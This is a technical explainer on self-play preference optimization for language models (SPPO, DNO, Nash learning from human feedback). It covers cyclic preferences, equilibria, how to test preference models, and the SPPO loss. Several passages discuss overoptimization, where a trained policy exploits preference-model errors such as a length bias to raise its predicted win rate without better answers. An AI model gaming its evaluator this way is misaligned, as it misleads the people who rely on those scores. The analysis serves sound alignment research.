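# Self-play preference optimization with a fixed preference model

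## The preference game and the fixed preference model

Self-play preference optimization is a family of methods for fine-tuning language models towards answers that people prefer. The language model generates several answers to a prompt, a separate preference model picks the better of two answers, and training makes the winners more likely. This repeats for a few rounds, with the updated language model generating new answers each time and the preference model staying fixed. The best-known methods, Nash learning from human feedback, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) and Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), appeared in late 2023 and in 2024.

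All three derive from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a text predictor into an assistant. In ordinary RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model that gives each answer a single score, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. The researchers who developed the self-play methods objected that one score per answer cannot capture all the information in the comparisons, so they wanted to train on the comparisons directly.

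### The loop and its parts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Researchers call this probability distribution a *policy* and write it $\pi(y \mid x)$. Training moves probability from some answers to others.

The *preference model* takes a prompt $x$ and two answers, $y$ and $y'$, and returns $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, the probability that $y$ is better. The probabilities for the two orderings must sum to one, $P(y \succ y' \mid x) + P(y' \succ y \mid x) = 1$, so an answer compared with itself gets one half. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proposes interpreting this probability as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. In practice, the preference model may be a small network fitted to human comparisons or a large general-purpose model instructed to pick the better answer.

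One round of sampling, labelling and updating is an *iteration*. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (SPPO), Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) sampled five answers to each of about 20,000 prompts per iteration. They compared the answers with PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, and updated the policy on the results. They used the same PairRM for all three iterations. In *Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO), Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge and added GPT-4's own answer, a *teacher response*, to the policy's candidates.

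Some methods also hold the policy near its starting point, the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They measure the distance by the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. With the natural logarithm its unit is the nat. If the reference policy spreads its probability evenly over three answers and the trained policy always gives the same one, the divergence is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 nats.

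### Three answers that no score can rank

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer has one score $s$ and that only the difference between scores matters:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(y) - s(y'))}}.$$

Chess ratings work similarly. The assumption rules out cycles because scores cannot fall from A to B, from B to C, and then from C back to A.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the preference model returns the following probabilities that the row answer beats the column answer.

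| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with 0.8, and C beats A with 0.7. For the Bradley–Terry model to match the first two probabilities, A's score must exceed B's by $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$, and B's must exceed C's by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. A's score then exceeds C's by 3.58, so the model predicts that A beats C about 97% of the time, while the probability in the table is 30%.

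A developer can still fit scores to these comparisons. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the maximum-likelihood fit gives B and C the same score and A a score about 0.41 higher, which predicts that A beats either one 60% of the time. A policy trained to maximise that score gives answer A every time, although C beats A 70% of the time. The ranking also depends on how many comparisons of each pair the developer collected. With ten times as many comparisons of C with A as of the other pairs, C gets the highest score instead. Munos and colleagues made the general point that a fitted score depends on the mix of answers in the training data, whereas an ideal preference model does not, because it records one probability per pair.

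Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person ranks the answers consistently. If a third of a population ranks the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the last third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward score can represent the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. It also shows that, with three or more labellers whose rankings follow a standard random model (the Luce model), the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. This model simplifies real populations, and the result leaves open whether the cycles occur among answers a trained policy would ever give or among bad answers, where they would go unnoticed.

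The numbers in the table are more cyclic than any population of consistent people could produce. A single ranking can satisfy at most two of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so across a population the three probabilities can add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.4. A neural network that outputs pairwise probabilities doesn't have this constraint, so it can produce this table.

### The game and its equilibrium

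Without scores, "better" needs another definition, and the self-play methods take it from contests between policies. The win rate of an answer against a policy is its average probability of beating an answer drawn from that policy:

$$P(y \succ \pi \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

Averaging again, over answers from a second policy and over prompts, gives the win rate $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ of one policy against another.

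Now let two players each choose a policy, and let each player's payoff be the win rate of their own policy against the other's. The payoffs always sum to one, so whatever one player gains the other loses. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices from which neither player can profit by changing alone. In this game there is always an equilibrium in which both players choose the same policy $\pi^*$, and that policy satisfies

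$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

No opponent beats it more than half the time.

For the three answers the equilibrium takes a few lines of arithmetic. Write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the probabilities of giving A, B and C. The mixture must break even against each answer, so its gains over one half must cancel its losses. Against an opponent who always plays A, B loses by 0.4 and C gains 0.2, so $0.4b = 0.2c$. Against B, A gains 0.4 and C loses 0.3, so $0.4a = 0.3c$. The probabilities sum to one, which leaves

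$$a = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad b = \tfrac{2}{9}, \qquad c = \tfrac{4}{9}.$$

C, which beats A, gets the largest share, even though the Bradley–Terry fit put it in joint last place. Each answer's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two, and A's win over B has the largest margin of the three.

The *duality gap* measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a survey of the field, give the standard definition:

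$$\mathrm{DualGap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Because the two players' win rates sum to one, the gap equals twice the best opponent's win rate, minus one. Always answering A has a gap of 0.4, since C beats it 70% of the time. Always answering B has a gap of 0.8. An even mixture of the three has a gap of about 0.13, and the equilibrium has a gap of zero.

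Social-choice theorists had described the equilibrium idea by the 1960s, under the name *minimax winner*, as a way of settling elections with cyclic majorities. It entered machine learning through dueling bandits, problems in which a learner sees only which of two options won, as when a search engine tries two rankings of results on its users. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that one option, called a *Condorcet winner*, beats all the others. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) dropped that assumption in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* and aimed for a randomised policy that beats or ties every other. They called it the *von Neumann winner*, after the author of the minimax theorem that guarantees its existence. When a Condorcet winner exists, it is also the only von Neumann winner.

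Munos and colleagues applied the preference game to language models in December 2023. They added a KL penalty for each player, which makes the equilibrium unique, and tested the method on text summarisation.

### One model on both sides

The preference game has two players, but Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one language model is enough. This avoids keeping two models, which takes a lot of memory. If both players start with the same policy and use the same learning algorithm, each faces an opponent identical to itself in the first round. Swapping two answers only swaps the outcome, so both players receive the same feedback and make the same update. They therefore remain identical in every later round, which makes the second copy unnecessary.

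Their method, SPO, has the same full name as SPPO but is a separate algorithm, and they tested it on simulated control tasks rather than on language models. The argument depends on the payoffs summing to a constant. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) point out that this property generally fails when the average win rate is replaced with a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight, though they show that the single-model shortcut still works for a broad class of such measures.

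In the three-answer example, self-play first favours A, which has the best win rate against an even mixture (57%). Once the policy mostly answers A, C becomes the winning reply. Once it mostly answers C, B wins, and once it mostly answers B, A wins again. The policy can circle the equilibrium without settling on it, so it matters whether a theorem concerns the *average policy*, the equal mixture of the policies from all rounds, or the *last iterate*, the single policy from the final round. Swamy and colleagues' main theorem concerns the average policy.

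### What "fixed" means

An answer's reward depends on the policy it is compared against, so it can change during training even though the preference model is fixed. For example, C's win rate is 70% against a policy that always answers A and 20% against one that always answers B, with the same preference table in both cases. This differs from maximising a fixed score, where each answer's reward stays the same throughout training.

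Because the preference model is fixed, every round is the same game, so the classical theorems on repeated play of one game apply and there is a definite equilibrium to approach. If developers retrained the preference model between rounds, each round would be a new game with its own equilibrium, and a small duality gap in the third game would not imply a small gap in the fourth.

The drawback is that nobody corrects the preference model when the policy starts producing answers unlike those in the model's training data. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026), an independent re-implementation of DNO, lists a related weakness of earlier methods, which is that a reward model or preference dataset fixed in advance goes out of date as the policy shifts. Rosset and colleagues had made the same criticism of reward functions. It applies almost as much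 to a frozen preference model fitted to a finite dataset. Munos and colleagues expected preference models to suffer less, but they conceded that with finite data a model's accuracy depends on how many comparisons of similar answers its training data included. They gave this as one reason for keeping the policy near the reference policy, and suggested adding new data to the preference model between rounds, which would mean no longer holding it fixed.

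Swamy and colleagues found that freezing a reward model partway through training consistently lowered performance in their control tasks. Those were reward models in simulated environments, so the result is at most a hint about the effect of freezing preference models that judge text.

### The preference model and true preference

Everything defined so far, from win rates to the duality gap, uses the preference model's probabilities rather than *true preference*, which is what the people concerned would actually prefer. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) stress in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* that developers never observe the true probabilities and instead estimate them from finite, noisy and possibly biased comparisons. Existing methods then treat the estimate as the truth. Ahmed and colleagues worry particularly about slim margins, where a small error can reverse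 which answer dominates.

The example partly supports them. Suppose people truly prefer C to A 52% of the time, with the other two probabilities as before, but the preference model estimates 48%. The true equilibrium gives A about 42% of the time. Under the preference model, A beats both other answers, so the equilibrium is to always answer A. The error changes the policy substantially, but people would prefer C to the new policy's answer only 52% of the time. In general, if every probability in the preference model is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, its equilibrium policy wins at least $\tfrac{1}{2} - \varepsilon$ of its contests against any opponent under people's true preferences.

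The preference model can be wrong about answers unlike those in its training data. Suppose there is a fourth answer, D, of this kind. People would prefer A, B or C to D 95% of the time, but the preference model gives D a 90% chance of beating each of them. The unique equilibrium is now to always answer D. This policy has a duality gap of zero, but its true win rate against any of the other answers is 5%. Self-play finds D efficiently because each round raises the probability of whatever the preference model favours. This is called *overoptimization*, which means that training keeps raising the win rate predicted by the preference model while true quality stalls or falls.

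Even a flawless preference model would not capture how divided people are over an answer. Horwitz and colleagues observe that an answer half the population loves and the other half hates can have the same average win rate as one that everybody finds acceptable.

Detecting D requires an *outside judge*, a person or model that had no part in the training, because no quantity inside the loop can reveal it. Munos and colleagues used a separate and very large model, PaLM 2 Large, to compare their summarisation policies. Such a judge also makes errors, but the policy has not been trained over several rounds to exploit them.

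## Choosing and testing the preference model

Self-play amplifies the preference model's mistakes, so developers should look for them before training starts, when the model is easier to replace. Some developers have used a small network that compares two answers, others a larger comparison network, and others a large general-purpose model that grades answers against a rubric. These options differ in cost, accuracy, and whether they can represent cyclic preferences, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

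### PairRM, a small pairwise model

PairRM, which labelled the answers in the SPPO experiments, is a later version of the ranker in *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023), a system for combining language models. The ranker was meant to pick the best of eleven models' answers to a prompt. Jiang, Ren and Lin argued that answers from good models often differ only subtly, and that a network scoring each answer alone can miss the difference. Their ranker therefore takes the prompt and two answers as input together, and each answer's score depends on the other answer. PairRM was trained on six datasets of comparisons.

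Subtracting one score from the other gives a relative score $s(y, y')$. Wu and colleagues converted it into a probability with the same function that the Bradley–Terry model applies to score differences, so a relative score of 0 means 50% and a relative score of 1 means 73%. In the Bradley–Terry model, relative scores have to add up. If $y_1$ leads $y_2$ by 1 and $y_2$ leads $y_3$ by 1, then $y_1$ must lead $y_3$ by 2. PairRM scores each pair separately, so it might put $y_1$'s lead over $y_3$ at 0.5, which no Bradley–Terry model can match, or at −0.5, which creates a cycle. Wu and colleagues describe PairRM as a general preference model because its scores need not add up. This is a weaker property than producing cycles, since with a lead of 0.5, $y_1$ still beats both of the others.

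PairRM is accurate for its size. LLM-Blender's model card, *Pairwise Reward Model for LLMs (PairRM)*, compares its verdicts with human ones on three test sets. PairRM agreed with people on 59% of Auto-J, compared with 62% for GPT-4, and on 85% of HHH-Alignment, compared with 89%. On human judgements from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, it scored 59% to GPT-4's 64%. Random guessing scores 34% on MT-Bench, which suggests that ties count as a third possible verdict, so 59% is better than it looks. However, the comparison is with models from 2023, and even GPT-4 disagreed with people on more than a third of the MT-Bench items.

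According to its model card, PairRM also processes at most 412 tokens (word fragments) of each answer. After three iterations of SPPO, Wu and colleagues' Mistral model averaged 2,163 characters per answer on a standard benchmark. That is over 500 tokens at roughly four characters per token, so PairRM would probably not process the end of a typical answer. PairRM's training data include UltraFeedback, the dataset from which Wu and colleagues took their prompts, which is an advantage because PairRM was trained on similar prompts. But UltraFeedback's preference labels came from GPT-4, so PairRM partly imitates GPT-4's preferences.

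### A large model with a rubric

For DNO, Rosset and colleagues put five of the policy's answers and one teacher response into a single prompt and asked GPT-4-Turbo to score all six. The rubric awarded up to six points for qualities such as correctness, expert knowledge and conciseness. Using GPT-4-Turbo this way requires no training of a preference model, and a large model can catch factual errors that a 0.4-billion-parameter network would miss. Rosset and colleagues expected a better annotator to produce a better policy but did not report how often GPT-4-Turbo's scores agreed with human labels.

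"Direct Nash Optimization" (DNO) called this set-up a best-effort general preference model because the judge compares answers side by side. The labels are less general than the name suggests, because the judge gives the six answers numerical scores, which always have an order. If A scores 5, B scores 4 and C scores 3, then A beats C. The judge scored each prompt's answers only once, so the comparisons DNO trained on could not contain a cycle, even though cyclic preferences were part of the method's motivation.

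Scoring answers together may also make an answer's score depend on the answers next to it. Rosset and colleagues noticed that the teacher's average score fell from 4.99 to 4.59 over three rounds of labelling as the policy improved, although the teacher had written its answers in advance. They were unsure whether this was harmless. Each round used new prompts, which could explain part of the fall. But in a variant that trained only on pairs the teacher had won, the teacher's average fell only from 4.99 in the first round to 4.87 in the third. If both runs used the same batches of prompts, as the set-up implies, GPT-4-Turbo graded the same teacher responses in both, and only the answers next to them differed.

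An answer's score probably depends on the other answers in the prompt. If so, a pair has no single value of $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, and the judge does not define one fixed game even if its weights never change. A developer can avoid this by showing the judge two answers at a time, but this requires more calls and makes preference cycles possible again.

### Larger pairwise models

*RLHF Workflow* (2024) directly compares single scores with pairwise verdicts. It trains two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same data, one as a Bradley–Terry reward model that scores each answer separately and the other as a pairwise model that picks the better of two answers. On RewardBench, a standard test of picking the better answer in a pair, the pairwise model did slightly worse on ordinary chat (98.3% against 99.4%), about the same on hard chat questions (65.8% against 65.1%),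 better on safety (89.7% against 87.8%) and much better on reasoning (94.7% against 86.4%).

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024), which introduces a self-play method called INPO, tests whether such a difference carries over to the policy. It reports the length-controlled (LC) win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where GPT-4 Turbo compares a policy's answers with its own and a statistical adjustment offsets its bias toward long answers. INPO reached 42.6% with the pairwise model and 37.6% with a Bradley–Terry model. Iterative DPO, a simpler way of training on winning and losing answers, scored almost the same with both, at 28.5% and 28.3% respectively. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems, the pairwise model raised INPO's score by 3 points and iterative DPO's by 5. The benefit seems real, but its size depends heavily on the training method and the benchmark.

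Pairwise models need a lot of compute when there are many answers, because eight answers make 28 pairs. INPO reduces this to eleven comparisons with a knockout tournament. It compares winners with winners and losers with losers, then compares the overall winner with the overall loser. If the preferences contain a cycle, the result can depend on the initial pairings. INPO discards the final pair if the overall loser wins. This would never happen with consistent preferences, so counting the discarded pairs requires no extra comparisons and can warn of cycles or of verdicts that change with the order of the answers.

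Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, found a way to keep cycles without comparing every pair. Their general preference model reads each answer separately, as a reward model does, but gives it a vector instead of a score. In the simplest case the vector has two coordinates, $(a, b)$, and the relative score of two answers is

$$s(y_1, y_2) = a_1 b_2 - b_1 a_2.$$

For vectors of length one, this is the sine of the angle from the first to the second. Three answers spaced evenly around a circle form a cycle in which each has a relative score of 0.87 against the next and beats it 70% of the time. Swapping the answers flips the sign of the score, so the two probabilities sum to one, and an answer compared with itself gets one half. If every answer has the same second coordinate, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Adding more pairs of coordinates lets the model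 represent any table of preferences.

| Preference model | Can its labels for one prompt form a cycle? | Consistent when two answers swap places? | Model runs for five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model | No | Always | 5 |
| Rubric, all answers in one prompt | No | Scores can depend on the other answers | 1 |
| Pairwise model such as PairRM | Yes | Not guaranteed | 20, using both orders |
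| General preference model | Yes | Always | 5 |

On RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues' best version beat a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a single score, by 7.4 points with a 2-billion-parameter base model and by 1.3 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. The gains at the larger size came from chat, while the Bradley–Terry model was slightly better at reasoning. *RLHF Workflow* reports the reverse pattern, so it is not settled which tasks benefit from dropping the single score.

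Better accuracy also did not reliably produce a better policy. Zhang and colleagues ran SPPO and a variant of it for three iterations with both kinds of preference model at both sizes, giving twelve comparisons between the two kinds on AlpacaEval 2.0. Policies trained with the general preference model had the higher raw win rate in all twelve but the lower LC win rate in ten. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their model gives higher scores to comprehensive answers, which the length adjustment then penalises. The larger Bradley–Terry model was 16 points more accurate on RewardBench than the smaller one (91% against 75%), yet after three iterations its policy's LC win rate was only 2.5 points higher under SPPO and nearly 2 points lower under the variant.

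### Checks before training

A RewardBench score is therefore a poor guide on its own, and a developer needs to test the preference model on the kind of comparison it will make. The obvious first test is its accuracy on human comparisons outside its training data. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* offers 16,038 human preference pairs on answers from 20 language models. Anyone testing PairRM on it should check for overlap, since PairRM was trained partly on earlier conversations from the same site, Chatbot Arena.

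Most such pairs contain answers from two different models, whereas self-play compares several answers from one policy, which tend to be more alike. The second part of the LMArena benchmark is closer to self-play. It has 32 sampled answers to each of 2,555 prompts, labeled as correct or incorrect, but it covers only questions with checkable answers. For other prompts, the developer has to sample answers from the starting policy and pay people to compare a few hundred pairs.

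The sizes of the preference model's probabilities matter as well as its verdicts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proposes *order consistency*, meaning that the model ranks answers correctly, as the main aim of reward modelling. Correct ranking is enough for picking the best answer by score, but methods such as SPPO average an answer's probabilities of beating several others. Suppose an answer truly beats two rivals 55% of the time each and a third 20% of the time, for an average of 43%. A model that gives 90%, 90% and 20% gets every verdict right, but its average is 67%, so training would make a below-average answer more likely. A *calibration* test checks the sizes of the probabilities, for example whether people choose the favoured answer in about 70% of the pairs where the model gives it a 70% chance.

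*Swapping the two answers* should turn a probability of 0.7 into 0.3. Jiang and colleagues warned that their ranker's verdict could change with the order. They shuffled the order during training and combined both orders when ranking. Zhang and colleagues say that pairwise models remain "highly asymmetric" even after shuffling, though they give no rate. A developer can easily measure how often the winner changes, and can remove the inconsistency by averaging:

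$$\bar{P}(y \succ y') = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(y \succ y') + 1 - P(y' \succ y)\big].$$

Averaging the preference model's probabilities over both answer orders ensures that the probabilities for the two answers sum to one and that identical answers get exactly one half, but it requires twice as many comparisons. If swapping the order often changes the winner, that is still a bad sign after averaging, because it means the model is poor at identifying the better answer.

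Equivalent answers that are worded differently need a separate test, because averaging does not guarantee that the preference model will rate them equally. The developer can paraphrase an answer, turn a list into prose or add a polite opening, and then compare the new version with the original. If people judge the two versions equally good, the model's preference probability should be close to one half. If it is consistently 0.7 for the version with the polite opening, the policy can raise its win rate by 20 percentage points by adding such openings, without improving its answers.

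*Preference for length* is the best-known case of this. People often prefer longer answers too, so the relevant measure is how much more often the model picks the longer answer than people do on the same pairs. Wu and colleagues ran into this problem after training. PairRM preferred the final policy from a rival method, IPO, to the final SPPO policy, but GPT-4-Turbo gave IPO's policy a lower win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 (22% against 31% for SPPO's). IPO's answers were about a quarter longer, and they concluded that IPO was exploiting PairRM's bias toward length. This evidence is indirect because the two policies also differed in other ways. Comparing PairRM's length preference with people's before training would have tested for the bias directly.

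*Best-of-n selection* is the closest approximation to training that can be run beforehand. The starting policy writes, say, sixteen answers to each prompt, the preference model picks one, and an outside judge compares the chosen answers with ordinary ones. When Wu and colleagues did this with PairRM and the original Mistral model, the LC win rate rose from 17.1% to 22.5%. If selection doesn't raise the win rate, several rounds of training on the same preferences are unlikely to help. An increase is weaker evidence that training will work, because training can reach answers that the starting policy would almost never write.

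### How common real cycles are

The remaining check is how often the preferences form cycles, which bears on whether a developer needs a pairwise model at all. The accuracy results above provide little evidence about this. Wu and colleagues cite Munos and colleagues' finding that predicting pairwise preferences directly is more accurate than using a Bradley–Terry reward model, and the RewardBench results are mostly consistent with it. But RewardBench consists of separate pairs, each with a designated better answer, so a model that gives each answer a single score could in principle get all of them right. The pairwise models' advantage on RewardBench must come from something other than their ability to represent cycles, such as reading both answers together or being easier to train.

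Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could learn cyclic preferences, using cycles they built from UltraFeedback's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They switched criteria between comparisons, so that A might beat B on honesty while B beat C on helpfulness. Their general preference model predicted 100% of these preferences, and the Bradley–Terry model predicted 50% to 63%. A model that gives each answer a single score can predict at most 67% of the preferences in a three-answer cycle. The results show that the general preference model can learn cycles when they exist, but not that people produce cycles when they judge answers as a whole.

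There are good reasons to expect some cycles. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) cites reports of them in both human and model-generated labels. It also shows that the three groups in the earlier example, each with a consistent ranking, produce a majority cycle whenever each group is smaller than half the population. More careful labelling would not remove this cycle.

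Noise can also produce cycles. If people are evenly split on each pair among three responses and a developer collects one label per pair, two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles, so a quarter of such triples will look cyclic. The cycles in Liu and colleagues' theorem may also come from noise. The theorem assumes the Luce model, which implies Bradley–Terry probabilities for pairs. If all the labellers share one set of Luce scores, the population has no cycles, and those in the theorem arise because a small panel's majorities vary by chance.

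New labels can distinguish between the two explanations. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is exactly as likely as its reverse, and neither can have a probability above one in eight. The developer can therefore have different people label each pair again in the triples that looked cyclic. If the same cycle returns in clearly more than an eighth of them, single scores cannot fully explain the preferences. For the evenly split population, it would return 30% of the time ($\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3}$). Cycles in a preference model's own outputs need a different test, because a network makes the same mistake every time. For these, the developer should first average over both orders and then ask people about the cycles that remain.

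The size of the cycles matters as much as their number. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) measures size by fitting one score per answer to the pairwise preferences as closely as possible and taking the largest remaining error. For three answers, the measure applied to log-odds is a third of their sum around the cycle. The three-answer table in the previous section gives $(2.20 + 1.39 + 0.85)/3 \approx 1.48$, while any Bradley–Terry model gives zero. The exact value over all possible answers is infeasible to compute, but sampled triples give a lower bound.

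Koriyama and Liang prove that when this number is small, the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty is close to the solution of ordinary RLHF. If the training method includes that penalty and a developer finds only small departures among the policy's own answers, the developer therefore has little to gain from modelling cycles and can choose the preference model on accuracy, calibration and cost. Without the penalty, even a slight cycle can move the equilibrium a long way, as in the earlier example with a 52% preference for C over A.

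## Running SPPO step by step

Once a developer has chosen a preference model, SPPO is probably the simplest way to run the loop. It needs no teacher model, and its loss is a squared error that ordinary fine-tuning code can minimise. The loss is derived from a classical rule for learning in repeated games, using an approximation that is excellent for small steps but poor for the step size that Wu and colleagues used. Training still worked well, so the derivation describes the direction of each update more reliably than its size.

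### The multiplicative weights update

The classical rule is the *multiplicative weights update*. In each round it multiplies the probability of every answer by a factor that grows with the answer's win rate against the current policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big)}{Z_t(x)}.$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy in round $t$, and $\eta$ is a step size the developer chooses. The *normaliser* $Z_t(x)$ makes the new probabilities sum to one.

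The two rounds below use the cyclic answers A, B and C from the earlier example, with equal starting probabilities and $\eta = 1$.

| | Start | Win rate, round 1 | After round 1 | Win rate, round 2 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.567 | 0.356 | 0.564 | 0.379 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.467 | 0.322 | 0.454 | 0.307 |
| C | 0.333 | 0.467 | 0.322 | 0.475 | 0.314 |

In round 1, A's factor is $e^{0.567} \approx 1.76$ and B's and C's are both $e^{0.467} \approx 1.59$, so A's probability rises a little. In round 2, C's win rate rises and B's falls because the policy now outputs A more often.

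The factors accumulate, so after several rounds an answer's weight depends on the sum of its win rates against all the policies so far, and with a small $\eta$ no single round changes it much. Wu and colleagues' convergence theorem, which concerns the average policy, builds on this property.

With $\eta$ as large as 1000, the same rule never brings the policy near the equilibrium mixture. The first round multiplies A's probability by $e^{100}$ relative to the others, so the policy practically always answers A. After the second and third rounds, it practically always answers C.

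### From the update to a loss

A language model cannot apply the rule directly. There are far too many possible answers to list, and changing the model's parameters changes all their probabilities at once. Taking logarithms gives a condition on one answer at a time:

$$\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} = \eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \log Z_t(x).$$

The left side is the *log-ratio*, the number of nats that the answer's log-probability gains in the round. A training program can compute it for any sampled answer by running the old and new models on that answer. The program can estimate the win rate by using the preference model to compare the answer with a few sampled opponents.

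The normaliser is harder, because it is an average over everything the policy might say:

$$Z_t(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\big[\exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big)\big].$$

A few samples estimate this badly when $\eta$ is large, since one rare answer with a high win rate can outweigh all the rest. Wu and colleagues avoided the estimate by replacing $\log Z_t(x)$ with the constant $\eta/2$. Training then minimises the squared difference between the log-ratio and what remains:

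$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\Big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)\right)^2\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\hat P$ is the estimated win rate. An answer that wins exactly half its comparisons has a target of zero, so the loss asks the model to leave its probability alone. Better answers have positive targets and worse ones negative targets.

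### What replacing the normaliser assumes

A policy's win rate against itself is always one half, so $\eta/2$ is the average of $\eta P$ over the policy's own answers. Because the exponential function is convex, $\log Z_t$ is at least this average, and the two are equal only when every answer wins exactly half the time. Otherwise, replacing $\log Z_t$ with $\eta/2$ makes the targets for all answers to a prompt too high by the same amount.

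For small $\eta$, the difference between $\log Z$ and its replacement is about $\eta^2/2$ times the variance of the win rates. In the three-answer example at $\eta = 1$, $\log Z$ is 0.5011 and the replacement is 0.5. If the model matched all three targets, the probabilities would sum to 1.001, which is a negligible error.

At $\eta = 1000$, $\log Z$ is about 566, and SPPO replaces it with 500. The exact update would raise A's log-probability by 1.1 nats, taking its probability from one third to almost one, and lower B's and C's log-probabilities by 98.9 nats. SPPO's targets for these changes are +66.7 for A and −33.3 for B and C. No model can reach A's target, because A's probability would have to be far above one.

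The constant has a justification for one special case. Wu and colleagues derived it as the normaliser under random preferences, where a coin flip decides which of any two answers always beats the other, as Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *S-SPPO*. With enough opponents, every answer wins about half its comparisons and $\log Z$ approaches $\eta/2$, but the number of opponents has to be very large compared with $\eta^2$. Against five opponents, $\log Z$ is 0.525 at $\eta = 1$, where $\eta/2$ is 0.5, but about 997 at $\eta = 1000$, where $\eta/2$ is 500. Getting within one nat at $\eta = 1000$ would take more than 125,000 opponents. If some answers really are better than others, as every preference method assumes, adding opponents does not remove the error.

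*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), an earlier paper, also fits log-probabilities by squared error and makes a similar simplification by setting its normaliser to one. Its argument requires a small exponent. The average advantage of an answer over the policy is zero, so the leading error cancels and only squared terms remain. The paper adds that the policy then changes very slowly, which makes the normaliser matter even less. Neither condition holds for SPPO's targets at $\eta = 1000$, where the corresponding exponent can be as large as 400.

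The replacement also changes which answers gain probability. Under the exact rule with a large $\eta$, an answer gains only if its win rate is close to the best available. If one common answer wins 90% of the time, the exact rule would lower the probability of another that wins 70%, while SPPO would raise both. This is arguably an improvement, since the exact rule would concentrate the policy on a single answer chosen from noisy estimates. The one half in the loss is best read as a baseline win rate, with SPPO encouraging answers above it and discouraging answers below it.

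### The procedure as run

Wu and colleagues took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, without the answers that come with them, and divided them into three parts. Each of the three iterations used a new part and went through these steps:

1. The current policy writes five answers to each prompt.
2. PairRM compares the answers with one another. Averaging an answer's probabilities against all five, itself included, gives its estimated win rate.
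3. The program keeps the answers with the highest and lowest average PairRM scores and drops the other three.
4. Fine-tuning minimises the squared error on the two remaining answers, with $\eta = 1000$.
5. The new policy takes over from the old one, both as the source of answers and as the denominator of the log-ratio.

Suppose the best of five answers beats the others with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. Its comparison with itself counts as 0.5, so its win rate is $(0.5 + 3.2)/5 = 0.74$ and its target is +240. If the worst answer beats the others with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, its win rate is 0.30 and its target is −200. Because every answer ties with itself, five-sample win rates always lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and targets between −400 and +400.

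Step 3 departs from the derivation, in which the loss averages over all the policy's answers. The three dropped answers still count as opponents, but the model never trains on them. Keeping only the highest- and lowest-ranked answers gives a stronger contrast per training example. It probably also selects for PairRM's mistakes, since an answer that PairRM overrates is more likely to rank first.

Because of step 5, the loss in each iteration measures change from the previous policy, not from the original model, so three moderate changes in the same direction can add up to a large one.

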